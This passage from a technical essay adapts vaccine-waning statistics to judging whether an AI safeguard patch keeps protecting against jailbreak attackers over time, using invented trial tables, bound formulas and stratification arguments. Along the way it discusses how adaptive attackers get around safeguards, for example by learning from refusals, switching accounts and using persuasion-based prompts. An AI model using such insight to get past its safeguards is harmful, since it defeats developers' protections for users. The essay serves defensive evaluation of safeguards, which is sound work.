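| Month 2 successes, comparison arm | 1,000 | 1,000 | 637 |
| Month 2 successes, patched arm | 250 | 750 | 499 |
| Incidence ratio, month 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Incidence ratio, month 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| R (95% confidence interval) | 1.00 (0.84 to 1.19) | 0.33 (0.29 to 0.38) | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.74) |
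| Month 2 efficacy implied by the incidence ratio | 75% | 25% | 22% |
| True challenge effect, month 1 | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| True challenge effect, month 2 | 75% | 50% | 50% |

Example B passes, as it should. Comparing its two hazard ratios would have suggested that protection had grown, with a p-value of about 0.04.

### Example C: a real loss that looks too large

In Example C, the test correctly rejects the hypothesis that the effect is constant, but the incidence ratio suggests that efficacy has dropped to 25%, while the challenge effect is actually 50%. If every attacker had waited until month 2, 4,000 would have beaten the old safeguard and 2,000 would have beaten the new one.

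The exaggeration comes from attackers who failed in month 1 and then learned how to succeed. They account for 250 of the 750 successes in the patched arm. Equally able attackers in the comparison arm who also tried in month 1 beat the old safeguard then, so they cannot have a first success in month 2. The month 2 ratio therefore includes 250 extra successes in the patched arm that have no counterpart in the comparison arm.

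Perényi and colleagues derive the size of this error for the case where the comparison arm's protection does not change. The incidence ratio for month 2 equals one minus the challenge effect, plus

The ratio is (share newly able to beat the patch × share who attempt in both months) / (share able to beat the old safeguard × share who attempt only in month 2).

The shares of attempts here cover only attackers who did not succeed in month 1. In Example C, the extra term is (0.10 × 0.25)/(0.40 × 0.25) = 0.25. Adding this to 0.50 gives the 0.75 in the table.

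If attackers only ever gain the ability to beat the patch, a larger loss always moves R further from 1. When attempts in one month are also unrelated to attempts in the next, the size of the exaggeration is easy to work out. In Example C, the share of attackers able to beat the patch doubled, an increase of 100%, while the incidence ratio tripled, an increase of 200%. The factor of two arises because only half of the attackers held off in month 1. (Perényi and colleagues' printed formula for the true increase divides by the share who would catch the infection on placebo. It should divide by the share who would catch it on the vaccine at the start, and with the printed version Example C gives 25% instead of 100%.)

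If some attackers gain the ability to beat the patch while others lose it, the test can even indicate that protection has fallen when it has risen. Suppose, in another variation on Example B, that 400 of the 1,000 attackers who could beat the patch no longer can in month 2, while 300 others now can. The challenge effect rises from 75% to 77.5%. But half of those who could beat the patch at the start succeeded in month 1 and have left the count, whereas all 300 newcomers are still in it. The patched arm therefore has 300 successes in month 2, the incidence ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.30, and the test rejects a constant effect in favor of a loss, with a p-value of about 0.03.

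A change in the old safeguard can also cause a rejection. If the patch in Example B stays the same but 1,000 more attackers can beat the old safeguard in month 2, the comparison arm has 1,500 successes instead of 1,000. R is then 1.5, so the patch seems to have improved.

### Example A: a rejection when nothing waned

In Example A, the new safeguard halves every attacker's chance of success in both months, yet the test decisively rejects a constant effect. The test fails because attackers have no fixed type. An attacker with a 30% chance of beating the new safeguard may fail in month 1 and succeed in month 2 by luck. The derivation assumed that anyone who tried and failed would keep failing, but in Example A everyone tries in month 1, so every success in month 2 comes from someone who had failed.

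The incidence ratio is even less accurate here than the hazard ratio. It implies an efficacy of 22% in month 2, while the hazard ratio implies 27%.

This error can occur even when attackers do not differ in skill. Suppose each arm has 10,000 identical attackers, with a 20% monthly chance of beating the old safeguard and a 10% chance of beating the new one. The old safeguard is beaten 2,000 times in month 1 and 1,600 times in month 2, and the new one 1,000 and then 900 times. The hazard ratio correctly stays at 0.50, but the incidence ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.56 and the test rejects with a p-value of about 0.04. Constant leaky protection keeps the hazard ratio unchanged when attackers are identical, while constant all-or-nothing protection keeps the incidence ratio unchanged. Neither ratio stays constant when protection is leaky and attackers differ in skill.

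Perényi and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the test can be read as a joint test that protection has not waned and that it is all-or-nothing, so a rejection may mean only that the vaccine is leaky. If a classifier misses some harmful requests at random, the developer already knows that its protection is not all-or-nothing, so a rejection alone is not evidence of waning.

The same point applies to the COVID-19 result, although Perényi and colleagues mention only an exact balance of gains and losses as an alternative explanation when they discuss that trial. If everyone had a similar risk, leaky protection would have little effect on the incidence ratio. Even if 5% of the placebo group had caught COVID-19 in the first interval, the ratio would have risen by only about 5%, and it roughly doubled. Depletion could double it only if a small group carried most of the risk and about half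 of that group's members on placebo caught COVID-19 in the first interval. That seems unlikely, so waning is the better explanation, but the test alone does not establish it.

### Allowing for attempts of varying strength

For vaccines that may be leaky, Perényi and colleagues fall back on a weaker test that Janvin and Stensrud had developed. It lets exposures differ in strength, such as the number of virus particles or the number of contacts during an interval. The null hypothesis is that, at each strength, the average risk is the same in both intervals. With arms of equal size, this implies

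P₂/(C₁ + C₂) ≤ P₁/C₁ ≤ (P₁ + P₂)/C₂.

The test rejects only if P₁/C₁ lies outside these limits by more than chance would explain. It requires the mix of strengths among exposed people to stay the same, though the number exposed may change. A new attack tool that made attempts stronger in month 2 would break this condition, and so might a rise in repeated attempts by the same attackers.

In Example A the limits are 0.25 and 1.85. The first incidence ratio, 0.50, is well inside them, so the test correctly finds no evidence of waning. In Example C the limits are 0.25 and 1.25, and the first incidence ratio exactly equals the lower limit. The test therefore fails to detect a real fall in the challenge effect from 75% to 50%.

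More data would not solve this, because the test can detect waning only if the incidence ratio grows by a factor of more than (C₁ + C₂)/C₂. That limit is 3 in Example C, and in a larger trial with the same proportions the ratio would still grow by a factor of exactly 3. Using these limits also reduced power in the COVID-19 trial, where Janvin and Stensrud's analysis could not rule out constant protection but the test that assumes all-or-nothing protection could. Perényi and colleagues expect that modelling how susceptibility and exposure strength vary together would recover some of the lost power, and leave this for later work.

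### Using records of attempts

Vaccine trials rarely record who encountered the germ, but an AI developer can see from its logs who made an attempt and when. The developer can therefore check the all-or-nothing assumption directly, because under the null hypothesis nobody who attempts and fails in month 1 can succeed in month 2. In Example B, nobody does. In Example A, all the month 2 successes in both arms come from people who failed in month 1. In Example C, 250 of the month 2 successes in the patched arm come from such people, and none in the comparison arm do. If people in the comparison arm fail and later succeed, that suggests chance affects whether each attempt succeeds, unless the old safeguard has weakened. If this happens only in the patched arm, waning is the more likely cause.

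The developer can also estimate the later efficacy from attackers who first try in month 2. None of them has already succeeded and left the count, and if attackers cannot tell which arm they are in, the late starters in the two arms should be alike. In Example C, late starters produce 500 successes in the patched arm and 1,000 in the comparison arm, which gives the correct efficacy of 50%. The method also works for leaky protection, and would give the correct 50% in Example A if some attackers started late.

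This comparison uses fewer successes, so its estimates are less precise. It also needs logs that identify failed attempts as reliably as successful ones. An attacker who has already practised on another account will look like a late starter. The developer must still assume that people who start late resemble those who start early in order to interpret a difference between the two months as waning.

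## Putting limits on how much protection was lost

The incidence-ratio test can show that protection has changed, but not by how much. In Example C, it implied a later efficacy of 25% when the challenge effect was 50%. Janvin and Stensrud instead calculate the highest and lowest values of the later challenge effect that fit a trial's counts. The range is often wide, but their method does not assume that protection is all-or-nothing.

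### The successes nobody can observe

As before, C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of attackers in the comparison arm who first succeed in months 1 and 2, P₁ and P₂ are the same counts for the patched arm, and the arms are the same size. The early challenge effect is 1 – P₁/C₁, because every attacker is still being counted when month 1 begins. The later challenge effect is defined for a hypothetical trial in which every attacker waits until month 2. In the real trial, some attackers had already succeeded by then, and nobody can observe how many of them would have succeeded in month 2 if they had waited.

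Janvin and Stensrud illustrate the problem with 40 people in one arm, of whom 3 are infected in the first interval and 5 in the second. If all 40 had been isolated during the first interval, the same 5 would still have been infected in the second, along with anywhere from none to all of the other 3. The second interval would therefore have had between 5 and 8 infections.

The same reasoning applies to each arm of a safeguard trial. If P₂* and C₂* are the month 2 successes there would have been if everyone had waited, then

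P₂ ≤ P₂* ≤ P₁ + P₂ and C₂ ≤ C₂* ≤ C₁ + C₂.

Janvin and Stensrud call this the exposure effect restriction. It holds if a month 1 attempt can affect month 2 only by succeeding. They imagine a treatment that stops an infection from developing after exposure, as antiretroviral drugs can for HIV. Under the restriction, people who were exposed and then treated should later face the same risk as people who were never exposed. The AI counterpart would be a backstop that withholds the harmful output whenever a safeguard fails. For the restriction to hold, attackers stopped by the backstop would have to do as well in month 2, on average, as attackers who had waited. The restriction can fail if attackers learn from failed attempts.

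The later challenge effect is 1 – P₂*/C₂*. The share of attackers who attempt in month 2 cancels, under the same assumptions as in the incidence-ratio test. Efficacy is lowest when P₂* is as large as possible and C₂* as small as possible, and highest in the opposite case:

Lower limit = 1 – (P₁ + P₂)/C₂

Upper limit = 1 – P₂/(C₁ + C₂)

At the lower limit, everyone who beat the new safeguard in month 1 would also have beaten it in month 2 after waiting, while nobody who beat the old safeguard in month 1 would have beaten that safeguard in month 2 after waiting. Janvin and Stensrud construct a population that behaves this way and still produces the observed counts, so ruling out this seemingly contrived case requires a further assumption.

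The next table applies the limits to the three invented trials.

| | Example A | Example B | Example C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison arm, possible month 2 successes after waiting | 637 to 1,997 | 1,000 to 3,000 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Comparison arm, true number | 1,360 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Patched arm, possible month 2 successes after waiting | 499 to 1,179 | 250 to 750 | 750 to 1,250 |
| Patched arm, true number | 680 | 500 | 1,000 |
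| Limits on the later challenge effect | –85% to 75% | 25% to 92% | –25% to 75% |
| True later challenge effect | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Early challenge effect | 50% | 75% | 75% |

The limits contain the true value in all three trials. They also contain the early challenge effect, so none of the trials can show a loss of protection, even though protection did fall in Example C.

Janvin and Stensrud recommend a one-sided 95% confidence limit below the lower limit for someone worried about the worst case, and one above the upper limit for someone testing whether there was any waning. In Example C these confidence limits are about –34% and 77%, so allowing for chance adds only about 11 percentage points to a range that is 100 points wide.

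The efficacy figures that analysts usually report rest on different assumptions about whether the attackers who succeeded early would have succeeded in month 2 if they had waited. The incidence ratio is correct if none of them would have, the hazard ratio if they would have succeeded at the same rate as the attackers still in the count, and cumulative efficacy if all of them would have. In Example A, these assumptions give 22%, 27% and 41%, all below the true 50%. Each figure uses the same assumption for both arms, but about 53% of the early successful attackers in the comparison arm would have succeeded in month 2, compared with 27% in the patched arm, where even skilled attackers fail more often.

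### The limits for a COVID-19 vaccine

Janvin and Stensrud applied their limits to the BNT162b2 trial, using the same two time intervals as the incidence-ratio test. They estimated an early challenge effect of 95%, with a confidence interval from 93% to 97%, and limits of 87% and 94% on the later effect. The upper limit on the later effect is slightly below the early estimate, which suggests waning.

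They also compared the vaccinated group's risk on early exposure with its risk on later exposure. If the placebo group's susceptibility did not change, the first risk divided by the second lies between

(1 – early efficacy)/(1 – lower limit) and (1 – early efficacy)/(1 – upper limit).

The estimates are 0.36 and 0.81, so the later risk was between about 1.2 and 2.8 times the early risk. But the upper confidence limit is 1.27, and a value of 1 means no waning, so chance could explain the apparent loss of protection.

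When Janvin and Stensrud extended the second interval to day 190, the upper confidence limit fell below 1. Another analysis, of depletion between the two doses, gave limits wide enough to be consistent with no waning. They conclude that the analyses together suggest waning. The evidence comes mostly from the longer interval, although the incidence-ratio test also rejected constant protection in the original interval.

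A developer can calculate this ratio of risks only if the old safeguard's strength has not changed. The limits on the later challenge effect do not require this, because they compare the two safeguards within the same month.

### What makes the range wide

Suppose the comparison arm has the same number of successes in both intervals, and the incidence ratio is r in both. The limits are then 1 – 2r and 1 – r/2. For a safeguard with 95% efficacy, r is 0.05 and the limits are 90% and 97.5%. For one with 50% efficacy, they are 0% and 75%. The limits are closer together when efficacy is higher, which is one reason the vaccine's limits were so much closer together than those in the invented trials.

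The number of successes does not appear in these formulas, so making successes rarer does not narrow the range. Janvin and Stensrud write that the limits converge if few events occur in the first interval, but this is true only if those events are few compared with the events in the second. In Example A, the 8,000 less skilled attackers succeed against the old safeguard only 2% of the time, so the group is hardly depleted, and the hazard ratio correctly gives 50% in month 2. Yet the limits for this group alone are –2% and 75%. The upper limit covers the case where all 160 attackers who beat the old safeguard in month 1 would have beaten it again in month 2, even though the typical chance was 2%.

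The upper limit depends on how the comparison arm's successes are split between the two intervals. The next table keeps the incidence ratio at 0.25, so efficacy appears to be 75% throughout. The last column shows how many times larger the incidence ratio would have to be before the upper limit fell below the early efficacy.

| Comparison-arm successes, later divided by earlier | Limits on later efficacy | Growth needed to show a loss |
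|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% to 92% | More than 3 times |
| 1 | 50% to 87.5% | More than 2 times |
| 2 | 62.5% to 83% | More than 1.5 times |
| 4 | 69% to 80% | More than 1.25 times |

If both intervals have the same number of successes, the incidence ratio has to more than double. Published estimates from the BNT162b2 trial imply that the placebo group had about 1.4 to 1.5 times as many infections in the second interval as in the first. The incidence ratio therefore had to grow about 1.7-fold, and it roughly doubled.

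A longer second interval usually narrows the limits, but it makes the later attempts less like the early ones. It may not narrow them much if attackers run out. In Example B, the comparison arm's successes halve every month, so all the later months together cannot produce more than the 2,000 seen in month 1. Even an endless second interval would only bring the limits to 50% and 87.5%. Shortening the first interval also narrows the limits, but it leaves fewer successes for estimating early efficacy.

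Splitting the follow-up into many short intervals makes the limits wider. Janvin and Stensrud extend their formulas to any number of intervals, but everyone who succeeded before the latest interval adds to the uncertainty about it. With equal comparison-arm successes each month and a constant incidence ratio of 0.25, the limits on protection in month 6 alone are –50% and 96%. A developer with six months of data would do better to compare two longer periods.

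### Stating how much depletion is plausible

An analyst who thinks the extreme cases are implausible can set a numerical limit on them. Perényi and colleagues use α for the largest factor by which waiting could raise an arm's month 2 success rate, relative to the hazard among attackers still in the count. They also assume waiting never lowers this rate.

Suppose protection has not waned and the old safeguard has not changed. Depletion can then make the month 2 hazard ratio too high by a factor of at most α. This happens when waiting would have multiplied the comparison arm's rate by α and left the patched arm's rate alone. So if there was no waning,

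(month 2 hazard ratio)/(month 1 hazard ratio) ≤ α.

Perényi and colleagues give an example in which the hazard ratio rises from 0.1 to 1 and the analyst has set α, the limit on depletion, at 5. Depletion could not produce a tenfold rise under that limit, so the analyst has to give up the limit, the claim of no waning, or one of the method's other assumptions.

In Example A, the hazard ratio rises from 0.50 to 0.73, so constant protection is possible only if α is at least about 1.45. The true factors are 1.85 in the comparison arm, where waiting would have raised the rate from 7.4% to 13.6%, and 1.27 in the patched arm. An analyst who set α at 1.3 would wrongly conclude that the safeguard had weakened. In Example C, the hazard ratio rises from 0.25 to 0.63, a factor of about 2.5. An analyst who set α at 2 would therefore reach the right conclusion in both trials and detect the real loss in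 Example C, which the original limits missed.

The assumption that waiting never lowers the success rate helps a little by itself. In Example C, it lowers the upper limit from 75% to just under 74%, which is barely enough to show a loss if we ignore random variation.

Perényi and colleagues admit that it is not obvious how investigators could agree on α. An AI developer could estimate it with paid testers. Half would attack the safeguard immediately, and those who failed would try again a month later, when the other half made their first attempt. Dividing the success rate of the testers making their first attempt that month by the success rate of those trying again gives the factor for that safeguard. Real attackers probably differ more in skill than paid testers do, so the developer should set α well above this estimate.

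### Using how often attackers try again

The upper limit also depends on how many attackers try again after failing. As Example C showed, attackers who fail in month 1 and then learn to beat the patch make the loss look larger than it is. The upper limit allows for as many of these attackers as possible by assuming that every attacker who failed tried again.

If only a share p tried again, Perényi and colleagues' derivation gives a lower upper limit:

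1 – P₂/(C₂ + p × C₁).

Setting p to 1 gives the original formula. In Example C, half of the attackers who failed try again, so the limit falls from 75% to 62.5%. That is well below the early efficacy of 75%, so the trial now shows a loss of protection. In Example B, the limit falls from 92% to 87.5%, which is still consistent with that example's constant protection.

Perényi and colleagues suggest estimating p from contact-tracing studies. A developer could estimate p by reviewing the logs of a random sample of accounts. The formula assumes that the old safeguard is all-or-nothing and has not changed, so it works better when a patch replaces another patch than when it replaces a classifier that misses at random.

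### Requests the patch does not cover

Developers can't directly observe the difference in skill that depletion creates between the arms, but they may be able to see its effects on requests that the patch does not cover. Epidemiologists call outcomes like these negative control outcomes. The treatment cannot affect them, but they share causes with the outcome of interest.

*Increasing efficiency and reducing bias when assessing HPV vaccination efficacy* (2022) applies this idea to vaccines against human papillomavirus, which target only some strains. Studies usually don't record sexual activity, a major influence on risk, but they often record infections with the other strains. Researchers can use those infections to detect differences in exposure between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and to make estimates from randomised trials more precise.

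*Debiasing hazard-based, time-varying vaccine effects using vaccine-irrelevant infections* (Ashby, Follmann and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to protection that changes over time. It studies the booster phase of the Moderna COVID-19 vaccine trial, in which participants chose whether and when to have a booster. When participants had symptoms, the trial tested them for the coronavirus and 20 other pathogens. In the trial's earlier, blinded phase, the vaccine had almost no effect on illnesses from the other pathogens, but people who had one of these illnesses had three times the odds of also getting COVID-19. The other illnesses therefore reflected differences in participants' risk of infection, but not the effect of the vaccine.

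Ashby and colleagues divide the hazard ratio for COVID-19 by the hazard ratio for the other illnesses. If differences between the groups distort both ratios equally, the distortion cancels. After this correction, the booster appeared to protect better and for longer against the Omicron variant than it had in the standard analysis.

To apply this to Example A, suppose that in month 2 every attacker still in the count also tries a kind of request that both safeguards handle identically. Skilled attackers succeed with these requests 30% of the time, and the others 1%.

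| Month 2 | Comparison arm | Patched arm | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers still counted | 8,640 | 9,320 | |
| Successes on covered requests | 637 | 499 | 0.73 |
| Successes on uncovered requests | 318 | 499 | 1.45 |

Dividing 0.73 by 1.45 gives 0.50, the correct answer. The developer does not need to know how many attackers remain, because those numbers cancel. The ratio of covered to uncovered successes is 2 in the comparison arm and 1 in the patched arm, and dividing 1 by 2 also gives 0.50. Ashby and colleagues use this second calculation for their estimates.

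The correction works fully only if skill matters equally for both kinds of request. If less skilled attackers succeeded with 10% of uncovered requests instead of 1%, the hazard ratio for those requests would be only 1.10. The corrected efficacy would be 34%, closer to the true value than the uncorrected 27% but still too low.

The method also assumes that, at any given time, the patch works equally well against everyone. All-or-nothing protection breaks this assumption, and the correction can then make the error worse. Suppose everyone in Example B who can beat the old safeguard can also succeed with uncovered requests. The patched arm has kept more of these people, so the hazard ratio for uncovered requests is 1.47 in month 2. The correction raises the estimated efficacy from 79% to 86%, but the true figure is 75%.

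Uncovered requests can also be a misleading control if attackers blocked by the patch turn to them instead. The patched arm would then have extra successes on uncovered requests that are unrelated to skill, and the correction would make the patch look stronger than it is. A patch that makes the model generally more cautious would have the opposite effect. In a randomised trial, the developer can check for both problems at the start, when the two arms still have the same mix of attackers. If successes on a kind of uncovered request already differ between the arms by more than chance would explain, that kind of request is unsuitable as a control.

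## Comparing only attackers who would have failed at first under either safeguard

By month 2, more attackers have left the comparison arm than the patched arm, so the hazard ratio compares different kinds of people. An analyst could instead compare only attackers who would still be counted in month 2 under either safeguard. This applies principal stratification, a method the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced in 2002.

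### Four groups of attackers

Each attacker has two possible results in month 1, one against the old safeguard and one against the new. These results put every attacker into one of four groups, called principal strata. The relevant stratum here is the attackers who would fail in month 1 under either safeguard.

Musta and Mooij give figures for an unnamed treatment that work equally well for a safeguard. Without the treatment, 80% of people have had no event by the end of the first period and 70% by the end of the second. With it, the figures are 95% and 90%. In a trial with 1,000 attackers in each arm, the counts would be:

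| | Comparison arm | Patched arm |
|---|---|---|
| First successes in month 1 | 200 | 50 |
| Attackers still counted in month 2 | 800 | 950 |
| First successes in month 2 | 100 | 50 |
| Hazard in month 2 | 12.5% | 5.3% |

Efficacy is 75% in month 1. The month 2 hazard ratio is 0.42, which suggests an efficacy of 58%.

A comparison within the stratum measures a causal effect because the assigned safeguard cannot change who belongs to it. Membership depends on what would happen to an attacker under each safeguard, so it is settled before the trial begins. *Hard, harder, hardest*, an article on surrogate endpoints in clinical trials, likens a principal stratum to a characteristic measured at the start. Random assignment gives each arm about the same proportion of stratum members, just as it gives each arm a similar mix of ages. By contrast, the safeguard that attackers received helped determine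 which of them actually got through month 1 without a success.

Nobody can observe who belongs to this stratum. When an attacker fails against the new safeguard, the developer cannot tell from the trial whether the same person would have beaten the old one. Testing people against both safeguards in turn would not solve this, because the first attempt gives them practice for the second. A developer can check whether a stored attack fails against both systems, but a stored attack doesn't adapt after a refusal the way a person would.

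### How large the stratum is and how well the patch protects it

The counts do limit the size of the stratum. In the example, 200 of every 1,000 attackers would beat the old safeguard in month 1 and 50 would beat the new one. If no attacker would beat both, 250 would beat one or the other, leaving 750 in the stratum. If all 50 would also beat the old safeguard, the stratum has 800 members.

| Result against the old safeguard | Result against the new safeguard | Attackers if the patch never helps | Attackers if it helps as many as possible |
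|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | 800 | 750 |
| Succeed | Fail | 150 | 200 |
| Succeed | Succeed | 50 | 0 |
| Fail | Succeed | 0 | 50 |

Statisticians use the term monotonicity for the assumption that the patch never helps an attacker. Under this assumption, everyone who fails against the old safeguard would also fail against the new one, so the stratum holds exactly 80% of attackers. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* explains that a trial's survivors in the control arm then all belong to the stratum, while those in the treatment arm are a mixture. Here, the 800 attackers left in the comparison arm are all members. The 950 left in the patched arm include 800 members and 150 attackers whom only the new safeguard stopped.

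In month 2, 100 of the stratum's 800 members succeed against the old safeguard. Between 0 and 50 succeed against the new one, because some or all of the patched arm's 50 successes could come from the other 150 attackers. Efficacy in the stratum is therefore at least 1 − 50/100, or 50%, and at most 100%.

With P₂ and C₂ again standing for the month 2 successes in the patched and comparison arms, the lower limit is

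1 – P₂/C₂.

P₂/C₂ is the month 2 incidence ratio, so the efficacy it implies is the lowest that the stratum could have. In Example B, the stratum's efficacy equals this lower limit, 75%, because the attackers whom only the patch stopped in month 1 still can't beat it in month 2. In Examples A and C, some of them can, and the stratum's efficacy is 50% in both, while the lower limit is 22% in Example A and 25% in Example C.

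Martinussen, Vansteelandt and Andersen (2018), in *Subtleties in the interpretation of hazard ratios*, give a formula for the values between the limits. Let π be the share of the patched arm's remaining attackers who belong to the stratum, here 800/950, or 0.84. Let S be the month 2 success rate of the attackers whom only the patch stopped, divided by the rate among stratum members in the same arm. The ratio of success rates within the stratum is then

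HR₂ / (π + S × (1 – π)).

If S is 0, efficacy is 50%. If S is 1, it is 58%, the same as the ordinary hazard ratio implies. It reaches 68% when S is 3, and matches the early efficacy of 75% when S is about 5.3.

Martinussen and colleagues admit it is unclear which values of S are reasonable. For a safeguard, this probably depends on the type of protection. If protection is all-or-nothing and does not wane, S is 0. If it is leaky, the attackers whom only the patch stopped are likely to be more skilled than average, so S would be above 1. A developer could roughly estimate S by paying testers to attack the patched safeguard, then giving those who fail some time with the old one. Those who then succeed approximate the group whom only the patch stopped, although practice will have helped some of them.

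### When a patch could help an attacker

A patch might make a model refuse one style of request but comply more often with another. A new refusal message might reveal what triggered the block. In Franco's tests, a persuasion-based method worked far more often on Fable 5.1 than on the older Fable 5, though the model writing the prompts had also changed.

Monotonicity can also fail through luck. In Example A, the patch halves every attacker's chance of success, so it raises nobody's chance. But if an attacker's luck against one safeguard is unrelated to their luck against the other, 12% of the skilled attackers would fail against the old safeguard in month 1 and succeed against the new one. Including the less skilled attackers, about 318 of the 680 who beat the new safeguard that month would have failed against the old one. Monotonicity is therefore a much stronger assumption than the claim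 that a patch never raises anyone's chance of success.

Even a few attackers whom the patch helps would reduce the lower limit. If the patch helps h of the 1,000 attackers in month 1, the comparison arm's 100 successes in month 2 may include up to h attackers from outside the stratum. The lower limit then becomes 1 − 50/(100 − h), which is 44% if h is 10 and zero if h is 50, the largest value of h that the counts allow.

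A trial can disprove monotonicity but not confirm it. If total successes in the patched arm ever exceed those in the comparison arm by more than chance would explain, the patch must have helped at least one attacker. If they never do, the patch may still have helped some attackers while stopping a larger number. Running stored attacks repeatedly against both systems is a better check because it can reveal attacks that work reliably only on the patched system.

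### A stratum whose members change

Even if we knew the stratum's efficacy exactly, we could not tell whether protection had waned. In month 1, no one has yet succeeded, so the efficacy figure covers all attackers. In month 2, it covers only those who would have failed in month 1 under either safeguard, and in month 3 the group is smaller still. Perényi and colleagues point out that the comparison on each date is causal, but the populations differ from one date to the next.

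An invented example shows how much this can matter. Of 1,000 attackers, 200 are experts and 800 are novices. Each month, half of the experts who have not yet succeeded do so, whichever safeguard they face. Each novice has a 10% chance of succeeding per month against the old safeguard and a 2% chance against the new one. These chances never change, and the patch never helps anyone. Efficacy is 36% in month 1. Within the stratum, it rises from 47% in month 2 to 75% in month 6, because nearly all the experts have dropped out of the comparison by then. The challenge effect, which covers all 1,000 attackers on each date, stays at 36%.

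*Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects to principal strata more generally, because the stratum is an unknown part of the population and may be too small to guide a decision. A stratum with at least 75% of attackers is not small, but it leaves out those who would succeed quickly against at least one safeguard, whom a developer has most reason to worry about.

### Two worlds with the same results

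Musta and Mooij raise a deeper problem that also affects the challenge effect. They construct two populations that each produce the survival figures above, even though the treatment becomes more effective for everyone between the two periods in one population and less effective for everyone in the other. The next table presents their numbers as a safeguard trial in which every attacker tries continuously, with group names added for clarity.

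| | Share of attackers | Success rate against old safeguard, month 1 | Month 2 | Patch's efficacy, month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strengthening world** | | | | | |
| Early-risk group | 52% | 37.7% | 0.5% | 76% | 83% |
| Late-risk group | 48% | 1.2% | 20.6% | 26% | 50% |
| **Weakening world** | | | | | |
| High-risk group | 21% | 94% | 85% | 75% | 73% |
| Low-risk group | 79% | 0.9% | 11% | 90% | 84% |

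Both worlds give 200 and then 100 successes in the comparison arm, and 50 both times in the patched arm, apart from rounding. No analysis of those four counts can distinguish the two worlds, even in a larger trial.

The causal measures also move in the wrong direction in both worlds:

| | Strengthening world | Weakening world |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy in the stratum, month 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Efficacy in the stratum, month 2 | 50% | 83% |
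| Challenge effect, month 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Challenge effect, month 2 | 51% | 77% |

This happens because the challenge effect is a weighted average of the groups' efficacies. Each group's weight is its share of the successes that all the attackers would achieve against the old safeguard. In the strengthening world, the early-risk group has about 97% of the weight in month 1, so the average is close to that group's efficacy of 76%. In month 2, the late-risk group has about 97% of the weight, so the average is close to its efficacy of 50%. The average falls even though the patch now works better against both groups, because most successes against the old safeguard would now come from the group that the patch stops less often.

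In the weakening world, the weight shifts towards the low-risk group, against which the patch works better. This shift more than offsets the decline within each group, so the combined figure rises. Musta and Mooij compare this reversal to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses in the combined data.

The earlier methods can't resolve the problem either. The limits on the later challenge effect are 0% and 83%, a range that contains the true values for both worlds. The incidence-ratio test rejects a constant effect with a p-value of about 0.003. Something did change, but a patch that had improved against every attacker would give the same result.

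### Whether the challenge effect gives the wrong answer

By Janvin and Stensrud's definition, which follows a fixed population, protection does wane in the strengthening world. If 1,000 attackers all made their attempt in month 1, the patch would reduce successes from about 200 to 50, preventing about 150. If they all waited until month 2, it would reduce successes from about 101 to 50, preventing about 50. In the weakening world, it would prevent about 150 in month 1 and about 200 in month 2.

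A developer deciding whether the patch is still worth its drawbacks, including blocked harmless requests, needs these population figures, and the challenge effect is correct for that decision in both worlds. It is misleading for a developer investigating whether attackers have found ways around the patch, who needs to know how the patch's effect on each kind of attacker has changed.

Musta and Mooij suggest averaging the individual hazard ratios instead, which gives every attacker equal weight. This average falls from 0.48 to 0.33 in the strengthening world and rises from 0.13 to 0.18 in the weakening world, so it moves in the right direction in both. But a developer can't calculate it from the trial's counts, which are the same in both worlds.

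The two views of waning differ less if the old safeguard's protection stays constant for each attacker. Perényi and colleagues argue that, in this case, the challenge effect changes whenever individuals' protection changes, unless gains and losses exactly cancel. Musta and Mooij agree that with constant baseline risks, a fall in the challenge effect means protection has weakened for at least some people, but they add that those people could be a minority with a high baseline risk.

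They also write that if a treatment has the same proportional effect on everyone, the ordinary hazard ratio equals each individual's hazard ratio. This is not true in Example A, where the patch has the same proportional effect on everyone but the ordinary hazard ratio rises. Their conclusion does hold for the two causal measures, which both stay at 0.50.

### Whether attackers' chances shift this sharply

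The strengthening world requires a large change in baseline risk. Over half of the attackers go from a 37.7% chance of beating the old safeguard to almost none, while the rest go from almost none to about 21%. Musta and Mooij acknowledge that this may look unrealistic, but point out that a virus can evolve and different variants can affect different groups.

Attackers' chances could plausibly rise this fast if someone published a tool that let novices beat a safeguard they could not beat before. A fall to almost zero is harder to explain if the old safeguard and its model are frozen, because existing methods should then keep working. Attackers' loss of interest would not change the challenge effect, which assumes that everyone makes an attempt. An update to the model in both arms could cause a large fall, as Chu and colleagues saw with human-written jailbreaks on GPT-3.5.

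A rise in some attackers' chance of beating the old safeguard can by itself make the patch's protection appear to fade. In an invented example, half of the attackers are experts with a 40% chance of beating the old safeguard in both months. The other half are novices, whose chance rises from 2% to 40% when a new tool appears. In both months, the patch prevents 80% of the experts' successes and 20% of the novices'. The challenge effect falls from 77% to 50%, although the patch works as well as before against both groups.

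In this case, attackers' success rate against the old safeguard would nearly double, from 21% to 40%, a sign to the developer that baseline risks had changed. The average risk also changes in both of Musta and Mooij's worlds. Attackers' success rate against the old safeguard is 20% in month 1, but if they all waited until month 2, it would be about 10% in the strengthening world and 27% in the weakening one. An ordinary trial can't measure these rates, but a four-arm trial with paid testers can.

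It is unclear how often such shifts happen. Piet and colleagues found a slow change, but their data follow jailbreaks rather than individual attackers and don't show how any one group's chances changed.

Martinussen and colleagues compare the general problem to an implanted medical device that eventually stops working. A trial that never records whether each device is working can't show when the benefit ended. Ideally, they write, researchers would randomly switch some treated patients to the control treatment at set times. A developer can do the same by briefly returning some accounts to the old safeguard, as in the second trial described earlier. If the developer also records the kind of attack each account uses before the switch, it can estimate efficacy separately for experts and novices, or for people with and without the new tool. Comparing each group's efficacy on the two dates would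 show whether the patch had weakened against that group or the mix of successful attackers had changed.

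## How adaptive attackers break the assumptions

The tests and limits described so far come from vaccine trials, where a germ that fails to infect someone in March is usually no better at infecting that person in April. But attackers study refusals, try again, change accounts and share what works, so they do get better. Each of these habits breaks an assumption, and most of the resulting errors make protection seem to fade when it hasn't, or to fade faster than it has.

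### Learning from failed attempts

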